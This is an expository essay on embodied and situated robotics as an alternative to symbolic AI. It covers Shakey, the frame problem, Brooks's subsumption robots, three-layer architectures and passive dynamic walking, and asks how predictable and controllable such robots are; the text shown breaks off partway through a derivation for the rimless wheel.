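# Embodied and situated AI as an alternative to symbolic AI, and how far such robots can be predicted and controlled

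## Symbolic and situated approaches to robots, and what prediction and control mean

Embodied and situated AI is an approach to building robots that took shape in the 1980s. Its supporters hold that a robot should choose its actions by continually sensing and responding to its surroundings, and that its body helps produce its behaviour. They offered it as an alternative to symbolic AI, in which a program reasons over explicit, human-readable descriptions of the world, usually to make a plan. An engineer can read that plan before the robot moves. This check is impossible for a robot that makes no plan, which raises the question of how far anyone can predict, limit or stop such a robot.

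### Shakey and the sense-model-plan-act cycle

The best-known symbolic robot is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute in California developed between 1966 and 1972. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993), written by two of Shakey's builders, describes a cart about the size of a small refrigerator. The robot got its name because its television camera shook so much when the cart moved. It also carried a range-finder and touch-sensitive "cat-whiskers", and a radio link connected it to a large computer that ran its programs. To suit the camera, the team furnished a few rooms with plain boxes and wedges, painted them red, grey or white, and arranged the lighting to remove most shadows.

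Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, named the method used by Shakey and its contemporaries "sense-model-plan-act". The robot takes sensor readings, uses them to build or correct a model of the world, plans inside the model, and then carries out the plan. Shakey's model was a list of statements in formal logic, such as inroom(o1, r2), which meant that object 1 was in room 2. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprints all 170 statements from one experiment. They give the positions of walls, doors and boxes, the robot's own position and heading, and the probable error in both.

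A planning program called STRIPS worked on this list. It described each action by a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. To go through a door, the robot had to be next to the door, in a room that the door connected to the next one, with nothing blocking the way. Afterwards, STRIPS deleted the robot's old room from the model and added the new one. STRIPS planned backwards from the goal. It tried to prove the goal from the model, and when the proof failed, it searched for an action whose additions would supply the missing statement. It then tried to prove that action's precondition.

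In the experiment, someone typed an instruction to block a particular door of the "clock room" with Box 2. Shakey was two doors away. STRIPS produced a five-step plan: drive to the door of the room in between, go through it, drive to the door of the clock room, go through that, and push Box 2 into place. The team called the room in between the "mystery room" because the model listed its contents as unknown. The program therefore took a picture before Shakey crossed the room. The experimenters had meanwhile put a new box in front of the far door. A vision routine measured the box, named it Box 3, added it to the model and assumed, "perhaps optimistically", that Shakey could push it.

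The next step of the plan was now impossible. But STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with blanks for the rooms and doors, and the program that supervised execution found another way to fill them in. Shakey was to go round through the computer room, enter the clock room by the door it had to block, and then push Box 2 to that door. Nilsson's text describes the planned run; the team later carried out the experiments and filmed them.

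So Shakey could recover from a surprise, which critics of symbolic robots sometimes forget, but it was slow. Brooks complains that all the early robots of this type ran "excruciatingly slowly", even in simplified, static surroundings and with the most powerful computers available, and that they spent most of their time on perception and model-building, with little left for planning or acting. In *Shakey*, a retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), Edward Feigenbaum guesses that the robot never covered a kilometre in total. This slowness is weaker evidence against the design than it looks, because the computers of 1970 were feeble. Feigenbaum also reports that three robots at Carnegie Mellon University, which he counts among Shakey's grandchildren, had together driven 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings by November 2014.

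Keeping the model accurate was harder. Some of the error came from Shakey's own wheels. The program raised its estimate of the position error after every movement, and once the estimate passed a set tolerance, it photographed a known feature, such as a doorjamb, and corrected the position. Changes made by somebody else could also make the model wrong. According to Fikes and Nilsson, STRIPS assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took effectively no time, and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. The model marked every room but the mystery room as known, so nothing would have triggered the program's precautionary picture in the others. A box that someone left there would probably have gone undetected until a whisker touched it. The experimenters did move things, but according to Brooks usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey never perceived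 the change as it happened, though it might detect it later if it affected the current step.

### The frame problem

Even when nothing else changes its surroundings, a robot that keeps a model of them has to revise it after each of its own actions. The routine that moves Shakey must obviously change Shakey's position in the model, "but what else should it have to update", in the words of Nilsson's text. The model may also state that Shakey is next to Box 1, which the move may have made false. The team had each action update only a small set of basic statements. Every other statement was stored with a list of the basic statements it depended on, and when a program fetched it, the system first checked that those basic statements were still in the model.

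This is part of the frame problem, which is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, one for an object's colour after someone paints it and one for its position after someone moves it. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. From the two rules alone, one can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N rules. A robot with ten actions and fifty properties to track would need nearly 500 of these rules, almost all of them obvious.

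Instead, a robot's reasoning needs a default rule that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a default must give way when an exception turns up, and adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion. STRIPS avoided the difficulty by stipulating that an action changed only what was on its two lists. Fikes and Nilsson later called this solution "vague and flawed", and it took other researchers many years to make it precise. Logicians have since developed formalisms that handle defaults, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the technical problem as more or less solved.

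Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem. A robot that lifts a teacup out of a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is. It can leave its record of the room temperature unchanged, but if there was a spoon in the cup, it must update the spoon's position too. A robot with many stored facts cannot check them all after every movement, so it should check only the relevant ones. Which facts are relevant depends on the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw "a regress of contexts" here, because the robot must already have picked out the relevant features to recognise the context, and it needs a broader context to pick them out.

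One reply is that people miss consequences too, so a robot may use a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that this leaves open how to decide, even roughly, which consequences are relevant. Fodor seems right, but how much this matters depends on the job. Shakey's builders could decide in advance what was relevant in its seven rooms. The problem gets harder as a robot moves beyond the settings its designers can list.

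### The situated alternative

According to Brooks, some researchers began asking around 1984 how a robot could cope with a changing world as quickly as people and animals do. Brooks, who was building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that "the world is its own best model." A robot that looks again whenever it needs to know something has no stored description to fall out of date.

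Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, applied this approach in software with Pengi, a program that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin. A symbolic program would have given each bee a name, such as Bee-27, and tracked it. As Brooks describes it, Pengi represented only the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now. If another bee takes over the chase, the description then applies to that bee, so the program has no record to correct. Agre and Chapman based Pengi on the observation that most of what people do all day is routine and involves little problem-solving or planning.

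The situated approach also drew support from outside engineering. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had watched people struggle with a photocopier whose built-in help system assumed that they were following a plan. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people use plans as a resource while they act, but that plans do not determine the details of what they do. She studied people, so her work is not direct evidence about robots, but it undermined the assumption that intelligent action in general consists of executing a plan.

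Dreyfus, a longtime critic of symbolic AI, was only half persuaded by Brooks's robots. He wrote that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they respond to fixed features of their surroundings and take no account of context or of changes in what matters. This criticism is fair. The robots' builders had settled what was relevant when they chose the sensors, so the early robots showed only that one can avoid the problem in a given setting.

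A situated agent chooses its actions by continually sensing and responding to its surroundings. An embodied agent has a physical body that helps produce its behaviour. An agent can be situated without being embodied, as Pengi was in its game. A factory arm that replays a recorded movement has a body but does not sense its surroundings. The textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* defines a situated agent more strictly, as one that gets information about its environment only through its own sensors. Shakey does not meet this definition because its experimenters typed in much of its model of the environment.

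A policy is the rule, programmed or learned, that maps what an agent has sensed (and its goal, if it has one) to its next action. Shakey and Pengi both had policies, but Shakey's used a model and a planner. It did not use them for every action, however. Kuipers and colleagues explain that Shakey's routine for passing through a doorway was a table of conditions and actions. The program went down the table to the first condition that held, performed the action beside it and started again from the top. Real machines mix the two approaches, and the disagreement is mostly over which part should control the robot.

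Adaptivity is the capacity to keep achieving a result when the surroundings, the task or the body change. *Embodied Cognitive Science* builds on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's idea that an organism adapts when it keeps essential variables, such as blood sugar, within the limits it needs to stay alive. Some adaptation follows a fixed rule, as when the pupil of the eye narrows in bright light, and an observer who has worked out that rule can keep using it. An animal that learns where to find food changes its own rule, so the observer may have to work it out again.

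### Four claims about representation

Brooks published a second paper in the same year whose title seemed to reject internal models of every sort, and both supporters and critics have often read it that way. At least four separate claims are involved.

1. *No representation.* Nothing inside the robot stands for anything in the world.
2. *No central representation.* Information about the world may be present, but it is scattered among the robot's parts, and there is no common store from which all of them read.
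3. *No complete representation.* The robot has no single model meant to hold everything about the world that its tasks require.
4. *No explicit model.* The robot has no separate description of the world that it consults or simulates before acting.

Only the claim that a robot has no representation at all entails that it has no complete, central or explicit representation. A robot might keep a map of one corridor in a central store and sense everything else afresh, so that its representation is central and explicit but far from complete. Another robot's map might be spread over many small circuits, each standing for one landmark, with no central store. A learned policy might have no component that its designers built as a model, yet its internal activity might still let researchers recover information about how the world responds to its actions. The policy would then have an implicit world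 model but no explicit one, and the claim that it has no representation would be false.

Shakey, the standard case of a robot with a complete model, does not fit this scheme neatly either. Its model was central and explicit, and its builders meant it to supply whatever the planner needed. Yet they deliberately left their vocabulary for describing objects incomplete, so that they could extend it as experiments required. They also marked one room as unknown and had the robot fill that gap in the model by looking.

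*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) argues mainly against centralisation. It divides a robot into parallel "activity producers", each connected to the world through perception and action, with no central system. *Intelligence Without Reason* rejects the criticism that the earlier paper advocated no representation at all. It allows partial models but dismisses a complete representation of the external environment as both unobtainable and unnecessary. However, the same paper also advocates robots with "no manipulable representations, no symbols", so some readers understandably took Brooks to be making a stronger claim. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (Müller, 2007) describes the proposal as "non-centralized cognition without representation", which combines two of the four claims, although evidence that cognition is non-centralized is not evidence that it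 works without representation.

### Predicting and controlling a robot

"Predictable" also has more than one meaning. Path prediction means predicting the particular movements a robot will make. Outcome prediction means predicting the result it will reach, or a limit it will not cross, whatever movements it makes. An example from *Embodied Cognitive Science*, used there for another purpose, illustrates the difference. People describe a lawn robot's task as mowing the lawn, but they want short grass, and mowing is only the method the designer thought of. The robot's owner may be unable to say where on the lawn it will be at noon and still be confident that the grass will be short on Sunday.

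A thermostat makes the point exactly. Suppose it turns a heater on when the room falls to 19°C and off when the room reaches 21°C, and in between leaves the heater as it was. Write T for the temperature of the room and T_out for the temperature outside. The room then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = h\,u - k\,(T - T_{\text{out}})$$

where u is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, h is the warming the heater provides, and k measures how fast the room leaks heat. Let h be 3 degrees an hour, and let k be 0.1, so that the room loses a tenth of a degree an hour for every degree of difference from outside. At 19°C with the heater on, the room warms as long as 0.1 × (19 − T_out) is less than 3, which means as long as it is warmer than −11°C outside. At 21°C with the heater off, the room cools as long as it is colder than 21°C outside. A room that starts between 19 and 21 degrees therefore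 stays there, whatever the weather does between those two extremes.

Nobody can list the times at which the heater will switch next week, because they depend on weather that nobody can forecast to the minute. It is still certain that the room will stay near its set temperature, as long as the engineer's assumptions hold. They would fail on a night of −15°C, when the heater cannot keep the room warm enough, or if the sensor were faulty or a window were open. The engineer needs a description of the room, the heater and the weather to make this prediction, although the thermostat itself contains none of them.

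Symbolic robots show the same difference between predicting a path and predicting an outcome. Shakey's five-step plan was a path prediction that anyone could read in advance, and it was wrong as soon as the experimenters put down a box. The outcome prediction, that the door would end up blocked, was still correct, though it would have failed if every route had been shut. A readable plan is useful, but its accuracy as a forecast depends on the accuracy of the model behind it.

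Control takes three forms. Designers shape behaviour before the robot runs by choosing its body, sensors, rules, goals or training. For the thermostat, they choose the two set temperatures and the size of the heater. Other mechanisms constrain the robot while it runs. One is a safety filter, a checkable component that overrides a chosen action when the action would break a stated limit. A simple example is a separate cut-out that disconnects the heater at 30°C, whatever the thermostat is doing. Shakey had a similar reflex that kept it from moving while a cat-whisker was touching an obstacle, but Shakey's own programs could switch the reflex off, which made it a weaker safeguard. Finally, someone can stop the machine, though stopping it can also cause harm. For example, if someone turns off a heater in January, the pipes may freeze and burst.

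Each form of control requires a different kind of prediction. Someone setting a limit on a robot needs to know which states are dangerous and how quickly the robot could reach them, but often does not need to predict its route. A person sharing a narrow corridor with a robot needs to know which way it will turn.

This report tests two claims. The first is that the more adaptive a robot is, the less predictable it is. *Embodied Cognitive Science* extends this to control, holding that the more an agent can acquire a history of its own, the less controllable it will be. The second claim, from Brooks, is that a robot can act competently without a complete representation of the world.

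## How Brooks's layered robots act without a central world model

By 1990 Brooks's group at MIT had built about ten mobile robots that relied far more on current sensor readings than on stored descriptions of the world. Their subsumption architecture had layers that ran in parallel, each linking sensing to action, and higher layers could override lower ones. Brooks published the rules and wiring of several of these robots, so anyone can check what they stored and how much of their behaviour a designer could have foreseen.

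In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) objects that the parts of a sense-model-plan-act robot form a chain, so the robot cannot move until every part exists, and changing one part can force changes to its neighbours. Brooks instead divided the work by what the robot would be able to do, and listed eight levels of competence. At the lowest level, the robot avoids contact with objects. It then wanders without hitting anything, and after that explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. At higher levels it builds a map, plans routes and notices changes. Near the top, roughly where Shakey's builders had started, it reasons about particular objects and plans how to change the world.

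### Modules, wires and timers

Each layer consists of modules that send one another short messages. A module is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a small number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks found that sixteen states were more than enough for any module he had written. He also added timers and a few registers, which each hold one value, to each module.

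Each module does very little. The one called "avoid", for example, waits for two messages, a force that sums up the nearby obstacles and a heading from elsewhere in the network. It adds the two together and sends a command to the motors only if the resulting movement would take at least a second. Either way, it then goes back to waiting and keeps no record of where the obstacles were.

Fixed one-way wires connect the modules. A register holds only the latest message, so a new message erases the previous one even if the module has not read it. The sender gets no acknowledgement, and Brooks says that messages get lost "quite often". This does little harm on a robot that senses continually, because another reading soon follows.

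A higher layer overrides a lower one by tapping into its wires. Suppression acts on a module's input. The tapping wire blocks the usual message and delivers its own, which the module handles as it would the original. Inhibition blocks a module's output. Both effects are temporary. In the 1985 design, Brooks set each period by hand, and one command from "avoid" displaced the lower layer's commands for 1.5 seconds. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes a later version in which the block lasts two ticks of the robot's clock, or 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. A higher layer in this version has to keep sending messages to stay in control, because the lower layer takes over again when the block ends.

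### Allen's three layers

Allen, the group's first robot, was about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres tall. It had a ring of twelve sonars, which measured distance by timing echoes and gave new readings every second. Separate machines did most of its computing and communicated with it by radio.

The lowest layer kept Allen from touching things. One module turned the twelve readings into a rough map of obstacles centred on the robot. Another treated each obstacle as pushing the robot away and added up the pushes. A third sent a command to the motors whenever the total became large enough. A separate reflex stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it.

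In the 1990 account, each push weakens with the square of the distance. Write d_i for the distance that sonar i measures and **u**_i for an arrow of length 1 pointing in that sonar's direction. The total push is

$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{\mathbf{u}_i}{d_i^{2}}$$

Suppose, using invented readings, that a person stands 1 metre to Allen's left, a box lies 2 metres ahead, and the other ten sonars all read 4 metres. An object at 4 metres gives a push of 1/16. Equal pushes from all twelve directions cancel out, so subtracting 1/16 from every push leaves only two. The person pushes Allen to the right with a strength of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, and the box pushes it backwards with a strength of 1/4 − 1/16, or about 0.19. Together these pushes point 101 degrees to the right of straight ahead, so Allen turns that way and moves off.

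The second layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, it produced a random heading, and the "avoid" module added this to the push from the obstacles. If the random heading is straight ahead with a strength of 1, the forward part of the sum is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 and the rightward part is still 0.94, so Allen sets off 49 degrees to the right. This command suppresses the lowest layer's command to flee at 101 degrees, but the lowest layer still supplies the push that bends the heading, and its halt reflex still works.

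The 1985 version used the fifth power of the distance instead of the square. With a person 1 metre away, Allen would turn 49 degrees under the square rule and 46 under the fifth-power rule. At 2 metres the turns are 13 degrees and less than 2, and at half a metre they are 78 and 88. A fifth-power robot therefore hardly turns away from people until they are close, and then swerves. The designer controls this difference by choosing one exponent, and neither version contains any description of a person.

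The third layer sent Allen to particular places. Brooks had planned to use cameras to pick out these places, but by 1985 he had finished only the part that accepts a goal, given as an angle to turn, a distance to travel and a final orientation. The third layer's headings replaced the random ones sent to "avoid". Allen might not go exactly where it was sent, because "avoid" could change a heading to steer around an obstacle. The third layer therefore added up the movements of the wheels and issued corrections until the robot was close to its goal.

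Brooks first tested the layers in simulation because the physical robot was not ready. The simulator added errors of up to 5 per cent to every turn and forward movement, and let sonar beams bounce off several walls before they returned. With the first two layers running, the simulated robot followed a squiggly path and hit nothing. With the third layer connected, it came close to two goals in succession, then went back to wandering. The physical robot, Allen, later behaved much as the design suggests. It sat in the middle of a room until someone approached and then, in Brooks's words, would "scurry away".

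Allen's next movement can be calculated from one set of sensor readings and one random heading. Its path over the next five minutes cannot be calculated in advance, because it depends on about thirty random headings and on everyone who walks past. The useful prediction is that Allen will not touch anything, although Brooks acknowledged that a fast enough object or a very cluttered room could still cause a collision.

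### Brooks's case for the design

One argument for the layered design was speed. In a sense-model-plan-act robot, a sensor reading must pass through every stage before it affects the motors, whereas in Allen's lowest layer it passes through only three small modules. Two later robots, Tom and Jerry, showed how little hardware such a controller could need. They were toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that reported only whether something was within a set distance. The whole three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates and could run at a few hundred steps per second.

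Tom and Jerry are also a clear example of emergent behaviour, which arises from parts interacting with each other and their surroundings and is not written into any single part. Each robot's top layer drove it towards anything that moved, and its bottom layer stopped it when something ahead was too close. An observer saw a car follow people without getting too close, although no module contained a rule about how far back to stay.

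Brooks also expected the robots to degrade gradually. If a higher layer stops working or takes too long, its override lapses and the layers below keep producing sensible but less ambitious behaviour. When Allen's third layer stopped, for example, the robot would wander safely instead of standing still. This argument does not cover a faulty layer that keeps sending wrong commands, because its continuing messages keep the override in place.

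A third argument was that no single model had to be right. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks blames much of the trouble with noisy sensors on fitting each new reading into a model built from earlier noisy readings. His example is the robot Herbert, whose programmer, Jonathan Connell, found that its compass gave different directions for north in different parts of the building, though always the same one in a given place. Combining those readings into one floor plan would put some corridors at the wrong angle, but a robot that only needs to respond the same way each time it enters a particular corridor can use the compass as it is.

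Brooks could test each layer on a working robot before he added the next. He debugged the lowest layer thoroughly and then never changed it. He also refused to build special surroundings for the robots, and let people unconnected with the research walk through the test area. This gave his tests an advantage over Shakey's, which relied on painted boxes and careful lighting. His claim that such robots are easy to debug, because one can see at a glance what they are doing, is weaker. Watching a robot hit a door frame shows that something is wrong but may not show which module is at fault. Brooks concedes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that it is sometimes hard to trace an action to one place in the system.

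The evidence that the design performed better than a symbolic one is weak. Brooks reports that Allen did better than the Cart, a model-building robot at Stanford, on comparable tasks and with much less computation. He gives no figures and acknowledges that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's.

### What Brooks denied

Brooks moved further from central world models between 1985 and 1991. In his 1985 paper, he called map-making "of crucial importance" and held that a robot living among people must model the world in three dimensions. He also allowed for a central representation, fed only by the most reliable sensor readings. By 1991, his principles for the laboratory's robots ruled out any central model of the world and any central point of control. They also avoided data structures that a program could inspect and rearrange, as STRIPS rearranged its list of statements.

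Brooks's layered robots could have memory. A module's state could depend on earlier events, and Brooks insisted that the robots were "not at all constrained to be purely reactive". His principles also allowed partial models, each covering only what one layer needed. Even Allen's lowest layer had one, a momentary map of obstacles.

Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić programmed in Brooks's laboratory, could return to landmarks it had already detected. As it followed walls and corridors, some of its modules detected landmarks such as a clear wall or a cluttered stretch. Each time Toto found a new landmark, an unused group of state machines assigned itself to that place and linked to the groups for neighbouring places. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button that activated the group for the destination. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the length of the route,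 until it reached the group for Toto's present position. That group then indicated the direction of the shortest route. As Toto reached each landmark along the route, the group for that landmark indicated the next direction.

Toto's groups of state machines stood for places, and the robot used them to reach places it could not currently sense. These groups formed a map by any ordinary standard, although no central store held it and no separate planner read it. Brooks concluded from Toto that such robots can make predictions, form plans of a sort and have goals. His robots therefore support the claim that a robot can do without a central or complete representation, but not the claim that it needs no representation at all. The philosopher David Kirsh objected at the time that many tasks require more representation than Brooks allowed.

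### Genghis and Herbert: what a designer could foresee

Genghis was a six-legged robot that weighed 1 kilogram and walked over rough ground. It had 12 motors and a controller made of 57 state machines. Brooks built the controller in stages, each adding a behaviour that a person could check by watching. The first stage made Genghis stand up, and the second made it walk without using any sensors. Later stages used the forces on its legs to adjust to uneven ground and to lift a leg over an obstacle, and used two whiskers to raise its feet before they hit something. The last stages used heat sensors so that Genghis walked only when it detected a person and steered towards a moving source of warmth.

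No part of Genghis's controller held a description of the robot's posture. Even a single leg had no common record, because different parts of the network drove its motors. A designer could still predict much of the robot's behavior. It would lift a foot if a whisker touched a rock, and it would stop if everyone left the room. The design did not determine where each foot would land, since that depended on the ground. Brooks believed that distributed control made Genghis robust on rough terrain. This is plausible, but he did not report a comparison with a centrally controlled robot of the same build, so the legs themselves may be part of the reason.

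Pattie Maes and Brooks let a six-legged robot learn when to activate its leg behaviours, using a switch on its belly that signalled when it had fallen. After about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two, the robot reliably walked with three legs on the ground at a time. The designers had supplied the leg movements but not the conditions for using them, so they could no longer tell from the program they had written how the robot would walk.

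Herbert had a more ambitious task, which was to wander through offices, find an empty soft-drink can, pick it up and bring it back to where the robot had started. It had 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser scanner for finding can-like shapes, and an arm with its own sensors. Connell did not let modules store anything for more than three seconds or let behaviours send messages to each other. Each behaviour read the sensors and sent commands to a network that resolved conflicts by fixed priorities.

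Instead, the behaviours coordinated by responding to each other's physical effects. When the laser scanner found a can, one behaviour drove the robot until its arm was in line with the can. The arm received no signal that the can was there. Its behaviours monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped turning. The arm searched for the can and placed its two fingers on either side of it. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the closed hand made the arm retract.

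Each link in this chain is a rule that a person can state in a sentence, and the rules make some odd behaviour easy to predict. If somebody put a can in Herbert's hand, the hand closed and the arm retracted, as if the robot had found the can itself. Herbert navigated by rules such as turning left after passing south through a door. It also used its hand as a memory, following one set of these rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were holding something. Handing Herbert a can on its way out would therefore have sent it home early, and taking the can away on the return trip would have sent it out again.

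For Brooks, these reactions showed that Herbert could take advantage of luck. They also show that it would have responded the same way to a can somebody was still drinking from, as long as the can fitted between its fingers. Its designers wanted empty cans, but a broken beam triggered the reflex whether or not the can was empty.

Another robot in the laboratory showed the same limitation more clearly. Ian Horswill and Brooks gave it two crude visual routines. One tracked a moving patch in the image but often lost it, and the other detected motion but produced many false signals. The robot followed moving objects reliably by switching between the routines when either failed. According to Brooks, it chased a black bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo, a mug moved by hand, and a toy car and a notebook that were each the same colour as the floor beneath them. The program did not represent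 identifiable objects. It therefore could not distinguish a colleague the robot was following down the corridor from somebody who crossed in front, though an observer might expect the robot to stay with the colleague.

Brooks warned that observers readily credit a robot with more internal structure than it has. Herbert, for example, seemed to plan paths and build maps but did neither. A supervisor who knows Herbert's rules can predict how it will respond to a can placed in its hand, but will probably get it wrong by reasoning from what the robot appears to want.

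Herbert's reliability is harder to judge. *Intelligence Without Reason* reports that it found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up over 100 times and navigated for many hours. It did the whole job, from setting out to returning with a can, "in one finale". These are mostly counts of successes, without a count of failures, so they do not give a success rate. Even if each stage works well, the whole job may often fail. If a job has four stages and each succeeds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the complete job succeeds only about two times in three. Hardware faults made Herbert less reliable still, as its chips worked loose in their sockets at least once every fifteen minutes on average. The finale shows that the design could do the task, which was impressive in 1989, but it does not show that Herbert could fetch cans dependably.

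### How independent the layers are

Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone of the US Naval Research Laboratory tried the design and reported the results in *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991). Their main complaint was that the layers were not truly independent. An upper layer interferes with the inner workings of the layers below it, so its designer has to know how they work, and a small change in a lower layer can force a redesign of the layers above it.

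Allen's wiring shows how a later layer could depend on the details of earlier ones. Its "avoid" module ignored small movements, because otherwise the robot would have kept twitching in response to distant objects. When the third layer had brought Allen to its goal and needed to turn it the right way, "avoid" would have discarded the command as too small. Brooks therefore added a module that bypassed "avoid" and sent the turn straight to the motors. This module also blocked the halt reflex, which might otherwise have interrupted the turn when an obstacle came into view. Anybody who later changed what "avoid" ignored, or what triggered the reflex, would have had to revise the third layer as well. The higher layers therefore depended on Brooks keeping to his rule of never altering a finished layer.

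Allen's lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, but the layers above could switch it off. Before starting a new journey, the third layer halted Allen and cut off several of the lower layers' signals for about two seconds so that the sonars could settle. Brooks notes that the robot could not move away from anything that approached it during that time. Shakey's whisker reflex could also be switched off. A safety override that must work in every case has to be placed where no other part of the program can suppress it.

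Hartley and Pipitone's other objection was that similar situations can require different actions. An object straight ahead is an obstacle to a robot crossing a room, but it may be the charging station to a robot with a low battery. If the sonar readings are the same in both cases, the robot cannot choose the right action from them alone, and a fixed order of priority among the layers will be wrong in one case or the other. The robot needs some record of what it is doing. Herbert kept one in its fingers, an ingenious solution that worked only because the state of the hand differed between the job's two phases. Maes proposed a more general solution, in which behaviours raise or lower one another's activation so that whole parts of the network switch on and off. Brooks adopted it in the programming language he used for the later robots.

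This made the robots more flexible, but it also gave the behaviours more ways to affect one another. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks acknowledged that the field had no analytic tools for predicting what conflicts and unexpected interactions would arise when a designer combined behaviours. He hoped designers would be able to prove that a single behaviour, such as following a wall, would succeed, but he had nothing similar to offer for a whole robot. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he also conceded that useful behaviour was not guaranteed to emerge. He compared this to the rules of thumb that symbolic programs use to shorten their searches, which also come without guarantees. The comparison is only partly fair, because a poor rule of thumb in a planner usually leads to a slow search or a bad plan, which someone can inspect before the robot moves, whereas a bad interaction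 between behaviours first appears in the robot's movements.

Brooks also did not know how many layers one could add. He listed how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours so that they cooperate among the problems that needed solving soon. Twelve behaviours form 66 pairs and twenty-four form 276, so doubling the number of behaviours roughly quadruples the pairs that might conflict. Fixed wires limit which modules can exchange messages, but any two behaviours can still affect each other through the robot's movements, as Herbert's wheels and arm did. Brooks could cite Attila, Genghis's successor, which had 23 motors and more than 150 sensors. But when he asked in 1991 whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems, he answered that nobody could yet say, and that the same was true of symbolic AI.

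### Putting a planner back on top

Many roboticists responded by keeping Brooks's fast lower layers and adding a planner. Erann Gat, who worked on such robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gave the standard account in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). The bottom layer, the controller, links sensors closely to motors and stores as little as possible. The top layer, the deliberator, uses a model to plan, which is slow. The middle layer, the sequencer, chooses which behaviour the controller should run at each moment and keeps track of what the robot has already done.

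Gat sorted the layers by the kind of memory they use. The controller uses current information, the sequencer also stores information about the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. Stored information can go out of date, so the parts that must react fastest should depend on it least. Suppose such a robot has to deliver a parcel. The deliberator plans which rooms to pass through, the sequencer selects corridor-following and then door-crossing, and the controller steers around people. If a door is shut, the controller only has to detect that the robot is making no progress. The sequencer can then try another method or get a new route from the deliberator.

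This at least partly meets both of Hartley and Pipitone's objections. The sequencer's record of the task lets the robot treat a charging station as an obstacle at one time and as a destination at another. The upper layers choose among behaviours and set their parameters instead of tapping into their internal wires, which makes it easier to change one layer without rewriting the rest. The robot's supervisor also regains a plan that people can read, although this plan no longer specifies the robot's exact movements.

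Brooks had already dismissed earlier hybrids of this type. He compared them to a chess program that seems to avoid a loss because it has pushed the loss further ahead than it can search. He thought the fast lower part improved performance a little, but the limitations of the reasoning part would reappear later. He was right that a planner with a wrong model still produces wrong plans, but in a three-layer robot a wrong plan does less harm, because the controller keeps avoiding obstacles while the robot finds a better plan. Connell seems to have reached a similar view, since after Herbert he designed a three-layer robot with a symbolic layer at the top and subsumption in the middle.

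Other critics accepted that an agent should deal with a real and changing environment but doubted that it had to be a robot. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposes that researchers build agents for real software environments, such as operating systems and databases. Experiments there require less money, effort and specialist skill, and researchers can repeat them more systematically.

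Etzioni's proposal avoids one of Brooks's main criticisms of simulated worlds, that their designers simplify them to suit the agent. People use an operating system for their own purposes and change its files independently of the agent. Like Pengi, an agent that keeps checking those files is situated without having a body. But software has no weight, springs or friction, so experiments with it cannot show how much of the steadiness of a robot like Genghis comes from its 57 state machines and how much from its legs.

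## How a robot's body can stabilise its behaviour without computation

A legged machine with no controller shows how much steadiness a body can supply by itself. By 1990 Tad McGeer had built a close approximation to such a machine at Simon Fraser University in Canada. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes its stiff legs, which are about half a metre long and swing from a hinge at the hip. One leg is a linked pair, with a member on either side of the other leg, which keeps the machine from falling sideways. Somebody starts it by hand at the top of a ramp, and within a few steps it settles into a regular walk. Tiny motors lift each foot clear of the ground, but gravity and inertia alone generate the walking motion.

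McGeer got the idea from a toy that waddles down a slope, and took his method from the Wright brothers, who learned to fly gliders before they added an engine. Later machines of this type did without the foot motors too. Tedrake (2024) describes a walker by Steve Collins and Andy Ruina in his MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics*. It has no motors or controllers, and its gait is a stable limit cycle, a repeating motion that the machine returns to after a small disturbance.

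### The rimless wheel

McGeer began his analysis with a simpler object, a wagon wheel without its rim. As it rolls downhill, the hub swings up and over one spoke until the next spoke hits the ground, and then swings over that one. Tedrake models the wheel with all its mass at the hub and assumes that the spokes neither bounce nor slip.

Let l be the length of a spoke, 2α the angle between neighbouring spokes, γ the angle of the slope and g the acceleration due to gravity. Let z be the square of the wheel's turning speed just after a spoke lands. Squared speed is convenient because it is proportional to kinetic energy.

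In each step the hub moves 2l sin α along the slope, so it drops by 2l sin α sin γ. The energy released by this drop raises the squared speed by

$$G = 4\,\frac{g}{l}\,\sin\alpha\,\sin\gamma$$

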